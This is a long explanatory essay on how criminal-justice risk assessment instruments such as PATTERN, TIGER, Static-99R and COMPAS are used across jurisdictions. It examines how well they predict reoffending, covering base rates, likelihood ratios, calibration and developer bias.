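At sentencing, a high score usually means the defendant loses a chance of leniency. In 1994, Virginia's legislature asked the state's sentencing commission to develop an instrument that could divert the lowest-risk 25% of prison-bound property and drug offenders to other punishments. The legislature chose the 25% first, and the commission then had to find a cutoff score that would produce it. If lawmakers had asked for 40%, some people who now score too high for diversion would have been classed as "low risk" with the same answers.

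In prison, the score may determine a person's security level. Michigan has four levels for its general population, numbered I, II, IV and V. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, Level I allows the most movement and focuses on education and preparation for release, while prisoners at Level V can move the least and are closely supervised.

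The state plans to begin testing a new way of assigning these levels at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026), the system will use real-time data instead of scheduled reviews and should predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped develop it.

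Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain the 30%. Nobody can tell whether the figure is impressive without knowing what it measures. In the first section's invented example, a stricter cut-off raised the positive predictive value by a third with no change to the instrument. Cartwright also found no public information on whether staff can override the result or what part AI plays in it. FOX 2 Detroit reports that the system uses AI, but the announcement does not describe the tool that way.

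Federal prisons use PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the US Justice Department introduced in 2019 under the First Step Act. It has about 15 items, with separate scoring for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. The items include fixed facts, such as criminal history, and the prisoner's record inside, such as recent misconduct and completed programmes. PATTERN estimates the risk of a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, and classifies that risk as minimum, low, medium or high.

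A high PATTERN level delays release. Eligible prisoners normally earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk. Medium- and high-risk prisoners can earn credits too, but they generally can't use them to leave prison early. The law allows an exception if they petition the warden and the warden finds that they would not endanger society, have made a good-faith effort to reduce their risk and are unlikely to reoffend. To grant the petition, the warden must therefore record a judgement that goes against the score.

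### Parole, with and without discretion

Prisons in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, have used an instrument called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression with 20 static and 23 dynamic features. Thresholds on the predicted probability sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use the risk level in their own evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole or on how strict a prisoner's regime should be. A high level can therefore count against a prisoner at several points, but it does not automatically determine any decision.

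Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months so that it reflects a prisoner's progress. Singh and Castillo found that most prisoners go longer between assessments, and that complete records are reliably available only near the end of a sentence. They also built alternative models in which progress in rehabilitation can never raise the score, which they present as fixing a limitation of the current model.

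Poland's prison service has been introducing its own system, PSORR, for more than a year. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, it covers everyone serving at least three months. A prison caseworker, a psychologist and a security officer each answer its questions independently, and the system combines fixed and changeable factors into a result between 20% and 100%. Staff repeat the assessment whenever the rules require a forecast of the prisoner's behaviour, such as before a first leave or when he becomes eligible for parole.

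The 20% minimum has annoyed some defence lawyers. Monika Gorząch, who practises in Katowice, told the newspaper that some of her clients pose no risk, yet cannot get below 20% whatever they do. Paweł Kobes, a specialist in prison law at the University of Warsaw, replied that nobody who has been to prison can have zero risk. He is probably right, but this only supports a minimum above zero, which could be 2%. If the figure is meant as a probability, about one in five of the lowest-rated prisoners should reoffend, which the authorities could check. If it is only a position on a scale, the percentage sign is misleading.

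Outsiders don't yet have the information to settle this. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry for the system's source code, the weight of each factor, and the false positive and false negative rates. The foundation had received none of these by late July 2026, when it filed a court complaint.

Polish judges are allowed to disregard the result. Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the division for prison cases at a court in Opole, told *Rzeczpospolita* that he finds the written part of the report more useful than the percentage because it shows what staff entered. He also weighs factors differently depending on the offence. A steady job matters a great deal for a man who failed to pay child support, and much less for one who insulted an officer.

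Louisiana allows no such adjustment. Since August 2024, only prisoners rated low risk by its instrument, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), have been able to seek parole. The Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* lists the low-risk rating among the conditions for parole, along with requirements such as 100 hours of pre-release programming. A prisoner can meet all the other conditions through his own efforts and still be ineligible because of his rating.

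ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. The ratings depend on factors including work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations, but not on good conduct in prison.

State officials and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER to direct more help to high-risk prisoners. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the highest-risk people extensive services, such as counselling and job training. Under the 2024 law, a prisoner with a high score loses his parole hearing.

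Two prisoners with the same score and similar records show what the law changed. Alonzo Allen had a moderate rating when he went before the parole board in 2021. A member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, the warden praised his work, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not broken his parole conditions. Calvin Alexander, who is 70 and nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had a hearing scheduled for September 2024. Officials cancelled it because of his moderate rating, so no board considered whether he would do well on parole. Allen's success doesn't prove that Alexander would have done as well.

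Parole releases have since fallen sharply, from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 185 in his first two years, according to a later ProPublica analysis. TIGER can't account for the whole drop, because the same overhaul required unanimous votes and three years of clean conduct, and Landry has appointed five of the seven board members. The board's director also says that an earlier reform had already depleted much of the eligible pool. The clearest effect of the scores themselves is that at least 70 hearings were cancelled between August and mid-December 2024. The policy was still in place in 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) reported on its likely cost in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*.

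### Supervision, and confinement after a sentence

Probation and parole managers often use scores to divide their officers' limited time. A high score typically means more frequent meetings, more conditions and a place on a programme, while a low-risk person may only have to check in occasionally. Supervision can also affect later scores. Alexander had once broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and about three decades later that history weighed heavily in his TIGER rating. A high score may contribute to the next one, because people with more conditions have more chances to break them.

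A score can affect whether someone convicted of a sexual offence is released when his sentence ends. About 20 American states allow courts to commit such a person to a secure facility, often indefinitely, if he has a mental disorder that makes him likely to offend again. The usual instrument is Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99 scale described in the first section.

Static-99R has ten items. Eight cover past offences and victims: earlier sexual offences, earlier sentencing dates, violence in the current case, violence before it, convictions for sexual offences without contact, and whether any victim was unrelated, a stranger, or male. The other two are the man's age at release and whether he has ever lived with a partner for two years. Total scores range from −3 to 12.

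A federal prisoner can reduce his PATTERN score by finishing courses and staying out of trouble, but a Static-99R score falls mainly with age. A man who scores 5 at the age of 39 drops to 4 at 40, and to 2 at 60. If a state refers everyone who scores 5 or more for a full evaluation, as a statute like Virginia's can require, his referral could depend on whether his release date comes before or after he turns 40.

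Clinicians examine a man who scores above the cut-off, and a court then hears the evidence and decides whether to commit him. But a man below it may never reach that stage, so the cut-off matters most as a filter. The developers also chose the labels for scores, and in 2017 they changed the one for 6 and above from "high" risk to "well above average". The new label makes it clearer that the comparison is with other men convicted of sexual offences, and a court may well find it less alarming.

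### A list of people who had not been charged

Police in Chicago applied scores to people who were not in custody. Their Strategic Subject List began as a pilot in 2013 with 426 people a formula had identified as most likely to be involved in gun violence. The early version relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested with a person who was later killed. It did not distinguish well between future victims and future offenders, who in Chicago often belonged to the same groups of young men.

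A high score had no fixed consequence. Commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do. Officers visited some people to warn them and offer social services, while others had no contact.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, published an evaluation in 2016 that compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being listed made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that detectives were using the list to find suspects after a shooting.

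Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Three deaths among 426 people is more than 40 times the city's average rate, so the formula had found people in real danger. But even if the police had kept everyone on the list safe, they would have prevented less than 1% of the killings.

The department expanded the scheme anyway, and eventually gave scores of up to 500 to nearly 400,000 people with arrest records. It stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, Chicago's inspector general reported that they had been unreliable and based partly on arrests that never led to a conviction.

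## How well do current instruments separate people who reoffend from people who do not?

Researchers have tested the older court and prison instruments in hundreds of follow-up studies, much more thoroughly than Chicago's list, and several teams have pooled the results. Most of these instruments rank people better than chance, typically with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.75. Far fewer researchers have checked whether the percentages attached to the rankings are right.

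### The 2012 review

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples covering about 24,800 people in 13 countries. The people came from prisons, secure hospitals and general psychiatric services, and just under a quarter of them offended over an average of about four years. The review covered nine instruments, including the HCR-20, LSI-R, Static-99 and VRAG. Few published papers gave the counts of true and false positives in the form the reviewers needed, so the reviewers wrote to the original researchers and obtained unpublished figures for about 60% of the people.

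The reviewers counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. In the table, the sensitivities and false positive rates are pooled estimates, and the other figures are medians across samples.

| | Violent offending | Sexual offending | Any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 93% | 76% |
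| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 66% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The last column looks different partly because of its cut-offs. About half of its samples used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a personality measure that many assessors now use to predict offending. The reviewers gave the PCL-R one high cut-off and no moderate band, so it probably flagged far fewer people.

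Results also varied widely around the medians. In the middle half of the violence samples, the PPV ran from 27% to 60%. The reviewers found no explanation for this variation in the age, sex or ethnicity of the samples, the length of follow-up or the type of instrument. Actuarial instruments did no better than structured professional judgement.

### What 41% and 91% mean

The instruments do better than a coin toss, even though only 41% of the people they flagged were violent. If an official flagged people by tossing a coin, about 32% of those flagged would turn out to be violent, because that was the rate among everyone assessed. The instruments beat the base rate by 9 percentage points for violence, 6 for sexual offending and 24 for any offending.

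The cut-off left little room for a difference larger than nine points. Suppose 320 of 1,000 people will be violent. At the pooled error rates, an instrument would flag about 730 of the 1,000, and about 294 of those flags would be correct. Even if it flagged all 320 violent people, only 44% of the 730 flags would be correct. The PPV is low largely because people rated "moderate" were counted as flagged.

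When the reviewers left out everyone rated moderate, the odds of violence were about 17 times as high in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. The original comparison, which included people rated moderate, gave a ratio of 6. Officials still have to decide what to do with those people, so the higher ratio applies to only part of a caseload.

The 91% figure can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can make the instruments seem able to identify harmless people almost every time. In a typical violence sample, predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 68% of the time. In some of the lower-risk groups that Slobogin describes, that prediction would be right more than 91% of the time, so a 91% figure there would be no improvement.

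In the 2012 samples, about 9% of the people the instruments rated low risk were later violent, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. The reviewers express this as the "number safely discharged", meaning how many patients a hospital could release before it should expect one to be violent. That number was ten for patients rated low risk and two for patients chosen at random. The gain was much smaller for general offending, where 76% of people rated low risk did not offend, compared with 72% of everyone.

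The instruments achieved this by clearing very few people. Of those who were never violent, 64% still received a moderate or high rating. A low rating was therefore fairly good evidence that someone was safe, while a moderate or high one was weak evidence that he was dangerous. (The PPV falls further where violence is rarer, as the next section explains.)

### Comparing the instruments

The 2012 samples mixed prisoners with psychiatric patients. In their 2022 review, Fazel and colleagues looked only at 11 tools that courts commonly use at sentencing. They found 36 validation studies covering 597,665 people, but most of those people were in studies co-written by a tool's developers. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

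The reviewers found no independent evidence for some tools. There was no eligible validation study of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses to divert lower-risk defendants from prison, and the two large studies of OASys were both by its developers. The 11 tools reviewed did not include the PSA, which judges use for bail decisions.

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients who had left secure hospitals. It pooled results only for instruments with at least three independent studies of more than 100 patients. The first four rows of the table come from the 2022 review and the rest from this one. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values consistent with the data.

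| Instrument | People followed | Outcome | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCRA | Federal supervision, US | New arrest | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Static-99 | People convicted of sexual offences | Sexual offence | 4 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.73 |
| LSI-R | Prison, parole and probation | New arrest, conviction or imprisonment | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |
| PCL-R | Men convicted of sexual offences | Violent or sexual offence | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |
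| HCR-20, history items only | Forensic patients | Violent offence | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | Forensic patients | Violent offence | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | Forensic patients | Violent offence | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | Forensic patients | Violent offence | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The PCRA (Post Conviction Risk Assessment), which US federal probation officers use, has the highest AUC, 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the LSI-R. That gap is not a good reason for a court to replace the LSI-R with the PCRA, because the tools were studied under such different conditions that two equally good instruments could easily get different AUCs. All the PCRA studies in the review followed people under federal supervision and counted new arrests, one of them for just six months. The large LSI-R studies included parolees in the United States and released prisoners in Australia,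 and counted anything from an arrest to a return to prison. The PCRA's 0.73 also comes from only two studies. Its interval is narrow because they included many people, but that doesn't show how accurate the tool would be elsewhere. The PCRA's AUC drops to 0.63 for sexual reoffending. Fazel and colleagues concluded that there was no clear difference between the tools.

In the forensic results, the HCR-20's ten history items ranked patients about as well as all 20 items did. This supports Baird's side of the old dispute about changeable risk factors, which holds that past behaviour predicts well enough by itself, at least for ranking, though it doesn't help a clinician decide what to treat.

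More recent reviews have produced similar numbers. Burghart (2025) summarizes a review of 29 studies, covering 256,125 people, on tools that police officers use. The pooled AUC was 0.67 overall and 0.64 for tools that predict partner violence. The revised VRAG, published in 2013, has a pooled AUC of 0.72 for violence and 0.65 for sexual reoffending across 15 studies, so the revision has made little difference.

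*The key role of base rates* (2025) covers 102 studies of four instruments, whose median AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.71. Only 24 of the studies gave enough information to pool error rates at a particular cut-off. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from those error rates. ODARA is the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, designed for police and other frontline workers.

| Instrument | Predicts | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
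|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | Sexual offending | 46% | 14% | 3.4 |
| ODARA | Violence against a partner | 82% | 39% | 2.1 |
| VRAG | Violent offending | 62% | 30% | 2.0 |
| LSI-R | Any offending | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |

Among these instruments, a high-risk flag from Static-99R is the strongest evidence that someone will reoffend, although its AUC is similar to the others. This is probably because its cut-off was stricter, which meant it missed more than half of the men who reoffended. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 69%. Studies of the same instrument used different cut-offs, and some didn't report theirs.

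### Why small studies and developers' studies look better

A study can follow many people and still contain very few reoffenders. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability*, a 2026 meta-analysis of men with a history of sexual offending, notes that the individual studies typically had fewer than 20 reoffenders. Suppose an instrument's true AUC is 0.70, and a researcher tests it on 150 men, of whom 20 reoffend. The measured AUC could easily fall between about 0.57 and 0.83 by chance alone.

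The highest AUCs often come from small samples. Among the studies in *The key role of base rates*, the VRAG's highest AUC was 0.87, in a sample of 25 people. ODARA's was 0.78, in a sample of 30, and the LSI-R's was 0.77, in a sample of 56. Fazel and colleagues saw the same pattern with Static-99. Small studies of that instrument accounted for five of the 12 highest AUCs in their review. They cite a guideline that a validation study should include at least 100 people who reoffend, which means following about 500 people if a fifth of them reoffend.

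Chance can produce low results as well as high ones, so small samples alone can't explain why small studies have a higher average. Researchers may be less likely to write up a small study with a poor result, which would raise that average. Fazel and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found no clear evidence of it, although such tests can easily miss it when there are few studies. Scoring may also be more careful in small studies, because a research team that scores 150 files itself is probably more consistent than hundreds of busy probation officers.

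Studies by an instrument's developers also tend to report higher accuracy. Researchers pooled 104 samples covering nine common instruments and compared studies co-written by an instrument's designers with independent ones. In the designers' studies, the odds of offending were 6.2 times as high among flagged people as among cleared people. In the independent studies, they were 3.1 times as high. By a standard conversion, these ratios correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.76 and 0.67. Designers and translators did not disclose their interest in the instrument in any of the 25 studies they co-wrote.

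Two earlier reviews had not found better results in studies by an instrument's own developers, but the developers of the VRAG wrote one of those reviews, and designers of other instruments supervised the other. According to Burghart, the newer review of police tools again found better results in developers' studies.

Developers may benefit from a good result because they can sell manuals, run training courses and appear as expert witnesses. This could influence which outcome they report or which cases they leave out, even if they are not dishonest. Even without any bias in reporting, developers may get better results because they know the scoring rules best and test the instrument on people much like those they built it for. In that case, their figures show how well the instrument works when experts use it, and a court that buys it should still expect lower accuracy. Independent testing is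 the remedy in either case, but Fazel and colleagues point out that government agencies provide most of the funding and often commission developers to evaluate their own tools.

Fazel and colleagues name OxRec, which had an AUC of 0.76 in a new sample, as an example of a better-quality tool. Seena Fazel led the team that developed OxRec, so by the standard of his own review, that figure also needs independent confirmation.

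### When the percentages are too high

Evidence on calibration is scarce. Only two of the 36 sentencing studies provide it, both on Static-99 and mentioned in the first section. Ogonah and colleagues found that only one of their 50 studies reported calibration, and mainly for this reason they rated 49 of the 50 as having a high risk of bias. They add that their checklist came from general medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

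Both Static-99 studies suggest that the instrument overpredicts reoffending. In the larger one, the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders was 1.90, so a man with a stated risk of 10% had, on average, a real risk of about 5%. The confidence interval was 1.75 to 2.07, so chance can't explain the error.

In the smaller study, from California, the ratio was 1.30, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The instrument may therefore have slightly underpredicted reoffending there, or overpredicted it as badly as in the larger study. The California result is too imprecise to cast doubt on the larger study's result.

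Falling crime is one likely cause of overprediction. *The key role of base rates* compares reoffending rates in the samples used to develop the instruments with more recent national rates. In the VRAG's original sample, 31% of people were violent again, while recent reconviction rates for violence were 13% in Austria and 21% in Germany. The comparison is rough because the original sample included Canadian psychiatric patients and the follow-up periods differ.

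Missing data could account for part of the gap. Fazel and colleagues note that most American studies in their main analysis could search only one state's records. A man who moved away and was arrested elsewhere would count as a non-reoffender, which would make the instrument appear to overpredict.

An instrument can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Other researchers found that the PCRA overestimated risk for older people on probation and underestimated it for younger ones. These errors partly cancel out, so a single ratio for the whole caseload could hide both.

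Because of these problems, *The key role of base rates* advises assessors not to interpret the predicted rates, and to report how a person compares with other offenders instead. This makes sense for deciding who should be seen first. It helps less when a court has to decide whether a man is likely to offend again, because he can be well above average risk in a group where hardly anyone reoffends. Under a law like Virginia's, which sets the cut-off as a score rather than a probability, the cut-off stays the same even if the risk at that score has halved.

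### The case for a moderate ranking

Defenders of the instruments can accept nearly all of this and still recommend using them, because a probation service can't supervise everyone closely and has to choose somehow. In the first section's invented example, an instrument with an AUC of 0.72 flagged 320 of 1,000 people, including 120 of the 200 who would reoffend. If the service had 320 places on a treatment programme and filled them by lottery, it would reach only about 64 of those 200. Giving the places to the flagged people would reach nearly twice as many, and a mistaken flag would deprive someone else of a place, which is less serious than years in prison.

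The usual alternative to an instrument is an official's unaided judgment. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that compared the two and found that instruments predicted better, even after accounting for flaws in the research.

The 2012 review supports a limited version of this defence. Fazel and colleagues judged that the instruments identified higher-risk people moderately well for treatment and management, but that the evidence did not justify detaining, sentencing or releasing people on the basis of the instruments alone. They also noted that the AUCs were similar to those of established scores for predicting heart disease. That comparison is fair for ranking people by risk, but the reviewers acknowledged that one could reasonably demand greater accuracy when predicting violence, because a false alarm can keep someone locked up.

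Ogonah and colleagues take a similar position on forensic patients. They would let clinicians consider a tool when allocating follow-up care if studies had shown it to have high specificity, but would not let it influence how long a patient stays in hospital without evidence of high sensitivity. Only nine of the 50 studies they reviewed reported these measures, so most of the tools in use have not met either condition.

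The argument for using these instruments to allocate extra attention also depends on that attention doing some good. The people most likely to reoffend are not necessarily those a programme helps most, and an AUC does not measure who would benefit.

Successful treatment would make an instrument look less accurate. If a hospital flags a patient as high risk and treats him intensively, and he never attacks anyone, researchers will count him as a false positive. Ogonah and colleagues think this probably lowers measured accuracy wherever staff act on the scores. The 2012 reviewers looked for the effect by comparing studies that followed patients forward from an assessment with studies that scored old files, and found no difference. They called for clinical trials to test whether these assessments reduce violence.

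## Why are most "high risk" labels wrong when serious violence is rare?

In the violence samples of the 2012 review, about a third of the people assessed went on to offend, as did 41% of those the instruments flagged. A judge setting bail usually worries about a much rarer outcome. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), police arrest 2% to 5% of released American defendants for a violent felony before trial in most places, and often fewer than 2% in New York City. At those rates, harmless defendants so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small false positive rate produces more mistaken flags than correct ones.

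### Working out the odds

The chance that a flag is correct depends only on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. To see why, write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Among N defendants, p × N will be violent if released, and the instrument flags s × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N will not be violent, and the instrument flags f × (1 − p) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by the mistaken ones removes N:

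odds that a flag is correct = (s ÷ f) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, written in terms of odds. The odds calculation in the first section uses the same rule, with s ÷ f as the likelihood ratio.

The formula also works backwards. If officials want a PPV of at least t, they need an instrument with

likelihood ratio ≥ (t ÷ (1 − t)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)

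For a target of 50%, t ÷ (1 − t) equals 1, so the required ratio is the number of harmless defendants for every dangerous one. At a base rate of 3%, that is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. Pollanen calls this requirement the Likelihood Ratio Wall and calculates it for other base rates and targets.

| Target PPV | Ratio needed at a base rate of 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
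| 50% | 99 | 49 | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| 75% | 297 | 147 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| 90% | 891 | 441 | 291 | 171 | 81 |

Pollanen estimates that current instruments have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 at the cut-offs officials use. At a 3% base rate, that gives a PPV of 6% to 16%. The formula applies to any method that flags some people and not others, including a neural network or a judge's intuition.

A "high risk" label is much more likely to be correct when the outcome is common. Pollanen puts the base rate for any new arrest at 20% to 30%, and at that rate a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough to make at least half the labels correct. A study that counts any new arrest can therefore make an instrument look far more useful for detention decisions than it would be for predicting serious violence.

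### One thousand defendants

Pollanen's direct evidence comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial instrument with a separate score for violence. ProPublica matched the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to their later arrests. Pollanen estimates from these data that a "high risk" label for violence has a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3.

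Suppose a court uses that label to screen 1,000 defendants, of whom 30 would be violent if released. The instrument flags about 12 of the 30 and misses the other 18. It also flags about 89 of the 970 who would not be violent. Of the 101 flagged defendants, 12% would be violent, compared with 2% of the 899 who were not flagged.

A prosecutor could truthfully tell the judge that a flagged defendant is six times as likely to be violent as an unflagged one. The defence lawyer could reply, also truthfully, that seven out of eight flagged defendants will not be violent, and that unflagged defendants will commit most of the violence.

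### The number needed to detain

Pollanen's "number needed to detain" is 1 divided by the PPV, the same figure that Singh calculated. Here, about 8.5 people would be detained for each one who would have been violent, compared with 2.7 in the first section's example. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the number rises as the base rate falls, from 6 at a base rate of 5% to 9 at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%.

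The idea comes from medicine, where the "number needed to treat" is 1 divided by the amount by which a treatment reduces the risk. Using the PPV in place of that reduction assumes that detention reduces a flagged person's risk to zero. This is true only if the person stays in jail for the whole follow-up period and attacks nobody there, and if the time in jail doesn't make violence more likely afterwards. If detention prevented only half of the expected violence, because trials often ended before the follow-up did, the court would have to detain 17 people instead of 8.5.

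The number could also be too high. It counts people rather than offences, so detaining someone who would have attacked three people counts the same as detaining someone who would have attacked one. It also excludes violence that never leads to an arrest.

Pollanen notes that effective medical treatments have numbers needed to treat of between 3 and 100. By that standard 8.5 would be quite good, but the comparison is of little use to a court, because a patient who takes an unnecessary pill usually loses little and hoped to benefit from it, while a defendant is jailed for months for other people's safety.

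### Can anyone adjust the score to fix this?

When an instrument's percentages are too high, its developers can recalibrate it by replacing each stated risk with the rate later observed. This corrects the percentages but doesn't make the "high risk" labels more accurate. In the first section's example, correcting the manual's inflated figures would change the top band's stated risk from 80% to 50%. The same people would still be in that band, and the same number of them would reoffend.

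Pollanen proves that converting the scores in any way that keeps everyone in the same order leaves the sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged at matching cut-offs, so the likelihood ratio is unchanged too. If a law sets its cut-off as a probability, recalibrating the scores can change who is above it, but officials could get the same result by moving the cut-off on the old scale.

The proof assumes that developers use one conversion for everyone. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, on the score for general reoffending, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Converting men's and women's scores separately would rank some women below men whose original scores were lower, and might improve the ratio a little. Any improvement would come from adding information about the person's sex rather than from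 rescaling the score.

Raising the cut-off can do more. ProPublica counted anyone with a medium or high violence score as flagged, and its figures give a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reprints the VRAG's original results for 618 people in nine risk categories, which allow a much stricter cut-off. The next table applies error rates calculated from these sources to 1,000 defendants with a 3% base rate.

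| Who gets a flag | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Violent people missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, medium or high | 53% | 28% | 1.9 | 16 | 271 | 14 | 6% |
| COMPAS, high | 40% | 9% | 4.3 | 12 | 89 | 18 | 12% |
| VRAG, top three categories | 38% | 9% | 4.0 | 11 | 91 | 19 | 11% |
| VRAG, top two categories | 16% | 1.6% | 9.8 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 23% |

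The last row shows that an existing instrument can reach a ratio well above 6 if officials use a very strict cut-off. The PPV is double that of the top three categories, and the instrument flags far fewer harmless people. But the court would miss 25 of the 30 violent defendants, and three-quarters of its flags would still be wrong.

Everyone in the VRAG's top category was violent again, so the ratio there is technically infinite. But the category had only nine people, and they came from the same sample the developers used to build the instrument, so there is little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

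For the PSA, Pollanen cites a statewide validation study with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence, and argues that a cut-off strict enough for a 50% PPV would flag hardly anyone. A rough calculation supports this. If the scores of violent and non-violent defendants formed two bell curves of equal width, an instrument with an AUC of 0.65 could reach a ratio of 32 only at a cut-off that fewer than one in a hundred million violent defendants would exceed. Real scores don't follow such curves exactly, and a small group of very dangerous people could stand out more than this calculation assumes. But the PSA's violence scale stops at 7 points, which limits how well it could separate them from other defendants.

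### How solid is the estimate of 2 to 6?

The formula is arithmetic, but the claim that current instruments fall far short of the wall needs data. Pollanen calculates a likelihood ratio from only one public dataset, covering 4,743 people in a single county. The rest of the support comes from AUCs, including a median of 0.68 across 19 instruments. AUCs are indirect evidence, because the same instrument can have very different likelihood ratios at different cut-offs. The pooled studies in the previous section give ratios of 1.5 to 3.4, which fit the estimate, though most of those studies measured outcomes more common than serious violence.

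Even for COMPAS, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two. The cut-off probably explains much of the gap. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, objected that counting medium scores inflates the false positive rate. A lower cut-off does raise that rate, but ProPublica chose it because the company's own guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The samples also differ. ProPublica's table covers 6,454 people, of whom 11.4% were violent again, while the base rate in Pollanen's sample is 17.3%.

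That 17.3% is probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year files included some people with less than two years of records, but only if they had reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the general reoffending file and raised the apparent base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein says the violence file has the same flaw.

The extra reoffenders inflate the PPV but have little effect on the likelihood ratio, because sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from only one column of the table. Pollanen reports a PPV of 47% in Broward, but if the violence file has the same proportion of extra reoffenders, the real figure is nearer 39%. The projections to a 3% base rate avoid this error because they use only the likelihood ratio.

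Those projections have a weakness of their own, which is that they assume the ratio stays at 4.3 when the outcome changes. The Broward data define violence more broadly than the violent felonies behind the 2% to 5% figure, and COMPAS might be better or worse at predicting the more serious offences. Still, it would have to be more than seven times as good to reach 32. The top of Pollanen's confidence interval is 5.8, which would raise the PPV at 3% only to about 15%. (Pollanen also argues that heavier policing lowers the achievable ratio for some groups, a claim that belongs with the evidence on unequal errors.)

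### The defendants whom nobody released

The strongest objection, according to Pollanen, is that researchers can observe new arrests only among defendants whom the courts released, which is known as the selective labels problem. If judges detained the most dangerous people, the base rate among everyone who comes before a judge could be well above 3%.

Pollanen accepts that the base rate may be higher and says this makes the analysis "more conservative", because a higher rate lowers the required ratio. This is backwards, because an estimate is conservative if correcting it would strengthen the conclusion, and this correction weakens the conclusion. If the true base rate is 6%, an instrument needs a ratio of about 16, not 32, so the original figure exaggerated the difficulty.

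More importantly, 16 is still far above 6. A flag with a ratio of 6 is right half the time only when the base rate is about 14%. Suppose a court releases 70% of defendants and 3% of them are violent. The overall rate would be 14% only if about 41% of the detained defendants would have been violent had they been released. The judges would then have detained 85% of all the violent defendants and only 21% of the others, which is better than any of the pooled results in the previous section. Many people are also in jail because they can't afford bail, not because a judge thought them especially dangerous.

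Pollanen also cites research by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, who compared defendants assigned roughly at random to stricter and more lenient judges. Releasing a marginal defendant increased violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. This is useful evidence about defendants judges disagree on, but we can learn little from it about those every judge would detain.

Pollanen's last reply is that if detained defendants are far more dangerous, judges can already identify them without an instrument, and if they are not, violence is too rare for the flag to work. The first claim is unconvincing because judges in many courts see the score before deciding, so some of their success could be due to the instrument.

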